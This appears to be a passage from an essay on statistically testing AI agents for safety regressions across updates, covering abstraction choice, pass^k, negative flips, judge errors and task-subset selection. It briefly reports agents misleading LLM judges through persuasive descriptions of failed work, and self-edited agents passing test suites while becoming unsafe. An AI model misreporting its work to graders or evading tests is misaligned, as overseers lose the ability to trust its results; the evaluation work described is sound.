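### How the abstraction changes the test

The same two samples can lead to opposite conclusions under different abstractions. One way to measure the difference between versions is the total variation distance,

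½ Σ |P_old(d) − P_new(d)|,

where the sum covers every description d. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if the versions never produce the same description. Hodoscope's density differences and bisimulation metrics are other ways to compare distributions, and they too depend on what the descriptions keep.

If the abstraction is too fine, almost every run gets its own description. Two samples of runs from an unchanged agent then share no descriptions, and their estimated distance is 1 although the true distance is 0. The coding-agent runs that Cho and colleagues studied came close to this, even with the commands sorted into categories.

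A coarser abstraction never increases the true distance, but it can reduce it to zero by merging opposite changes. Suppose no run contains both of these faults:

| Fault | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refund before confirmation | 3% | 1% |
| Refund to the wrong card | 1% | 3% |
| Either fault | 4% | 4% |

The updated agent sends three times as many refunds to the wrong card, but a test that records only "safe" or "unsafe" will find no difference between the versions, however many runs the tester adds. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency in both the mix of action types and their order. These two measures can give different results for an update for the same reason that unordered and strict matching give different results for runs C and D.

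For known risks, the tester can check each named property separately. Checking more properties raises the chance that at least one test gives a false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold. A single test at the 5 per cent significance level needs about 770 runs per version to detect a rise from 1 to 3 per cent. Dividing that 5 per cent equally among four properties increases the number to about 1,090, and dividing it among 100 classes of behavior increases it to about 1,820.

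If a language model judges which runs are unsafe, its errors can also hide a regression. Suppose the judge flags 90 per cent of the old version's unsafe runs but 30 per cent of the new version's, perhaps because the new version describes its work more persuasively. If the true rates of unsafe runs are 1 and 3 per cent, the measured rate is 0.9 per cent for both. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that showing judges the agent's final message made them accept more failed programming runs, and that the effect varied in size between agents. So even when the same judge is used for both versions, people should check a sample of its verdicts on each.

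### pass^k and tasks that flip

An average score also hides whether an agent is slightly unreliable on every task or always fails on a few. The measure pass^k estimates the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If a task has c successes in m runs, its value is

C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. The final score is the average over all tasks. It differs from pass@k, which requires only one success in k attempts. For safety, pass^k is the more relevant of the two, because a later correct refund doesn't undo an earlier one to the wrong card.

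The pass^k estimate for a single task can be misleading. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. It interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent and the runs are independent, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. The formula is correct on average over many samples, but ten runs are too few to estimate the chance of eight successes in a row on one task.

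Even over many tasks, pass^k usually can't be worked out from the average score. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that the usual interpretation assumes independent, identically distributed trials, an assumption that fails when some tasks are harder than others. In one setup Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 34.4 per cent. If every task had that rate, pass^5 would be about 0.5 per cent. It was 15.5 per cent, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time.

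Here is what happens with three versions of an agent on ten tasks, counting a run as a success if it is safe:

| Version | Safe runs on each task | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% on every task | 90% | 43% |
| 2 | 100% on tasks 1 to 9, 0% on task 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 0% on task 1, 100% on tasks 2 to 10 | 90% | 90% |

All the versions have the same average, and only version 1 has a different pass^8. If a shop replaces version 2 with version 3, both scores stay the same, but every customer with task 1 now gets an unsafe run.

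Researchers call it a negative flip when the new model fails an item the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of all items. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the items the old model got right. If the old model solved 100 of 200 tasks and the new one fails 10 of those 100, the rate is 5 per cent by the first definition and 10 per cent by the second.

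Small average gains often hide many flips. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that improved performance less. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked old and new versions of two small models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, but the new version did reliably better on 11.0 per cent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 per cent. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. Testing each version only once at temperature zero missed 42 per cent of these reliable changes, and 25 per cent of the changes it flagged were not reliable.

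These are exam questions, so they don't show how often agents flip from safe to unsafe. But the pattern seems likely to carry over to agents, because an update can improve performance on some kinds of task and worsen it on others. Sheng and Lu tried to predict which items would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence, and found that no signal worked best for every task and update, so a shop would still have to run its important tasks on the new version.

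*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests, which compare the results for each task before and after a change. One, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the changes by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases. The test uses more information than pass^k, but opposite flips can still cancel out, as they do between versions 2 and 3, so the tester also has to look at the individual tasks.

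Eight runs per version are enough to detect a task that flips from all safe to all unsafe, even after correcting for 100 tasks. Running the whole suite this way would take 1,600 runs. But detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 1 to 3 per cent on a single task takes about 770 runs per version. Per-task tests are therefore good at finding large changes on particular tasks, while pooling the tasks is better for finding a small change that affects them all.

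### Testing fewer tasks

Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose tasks by how the agent behaved in earlier runs. They group the tasks by whether the agent passed or failed. They then remove clues to the result from the run logs, convert the logs into embeddings, and select the tasks closest to the center of each group.

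They tested this on 31,779 runs from five coding-agent frameworks. Running only 10 per cent of the tasks cut the cost by about 90 per cent, and the median error in the estimated success rate was below 5 percentage points. With 5 or 10 per cent of the tasks, the average error was 3 to 11 per cent smaller than with the best simple method, which sampled randomly within groups based on past results. Most of the saving therefore comes from running fewer tasks, and the embeddings improve the estimate modestly.

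Choosing typical runs is probably a mistake when testing for rare unsafe behavior. Ayyad and colleagues criticize random sampling because it can include too many unusual cases, but safety testers often want those cases. If the agent opened a stranger's order during a task, that task may be far from the center of its group and so not be chosen. If the success check ignores that read, the task is also grouped with hundreds of ordinary tasks that passed.

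Random selection misses rare problems too, but not always the same ones. If 5 of 500 tasks reveal an unsafe behavior, a random 10 per cent of the tasks has a 59 per cent chance of including none of them. With a new random selection for each of ten updates, the chance of missing all five every time falls below 1 per cent. A fixed selection that leaves them out will miss them at every update until someone changes the selection.

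An accurate average is also weak evidence that a subset can catch a regression. An error of 5 points is larger than the 2-point rise from 1 to 3 per cent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which tested subsets on a company's evolving agent, acknowledges that its accuracy measures do not directly assess regression detection or release decisions.

A safer plan is to run every task that has ever produced an unsafe run, along with tasks that involve risky actions such as payments, and to add a new random sample of the rest each time. Replaying recorded failures can cover the known faults in the surrounding code at little cost. The suite also needs new tasks when the rules change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), language models repeatedly edited agents to make them more efficient, and some of the edited agents passed the complete original test suite but became unsafe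 when authorization depended on something new. If the shop starts requiring a manager's approval for large refunds, tests written before that rule can't show whether the agent asks for approval.
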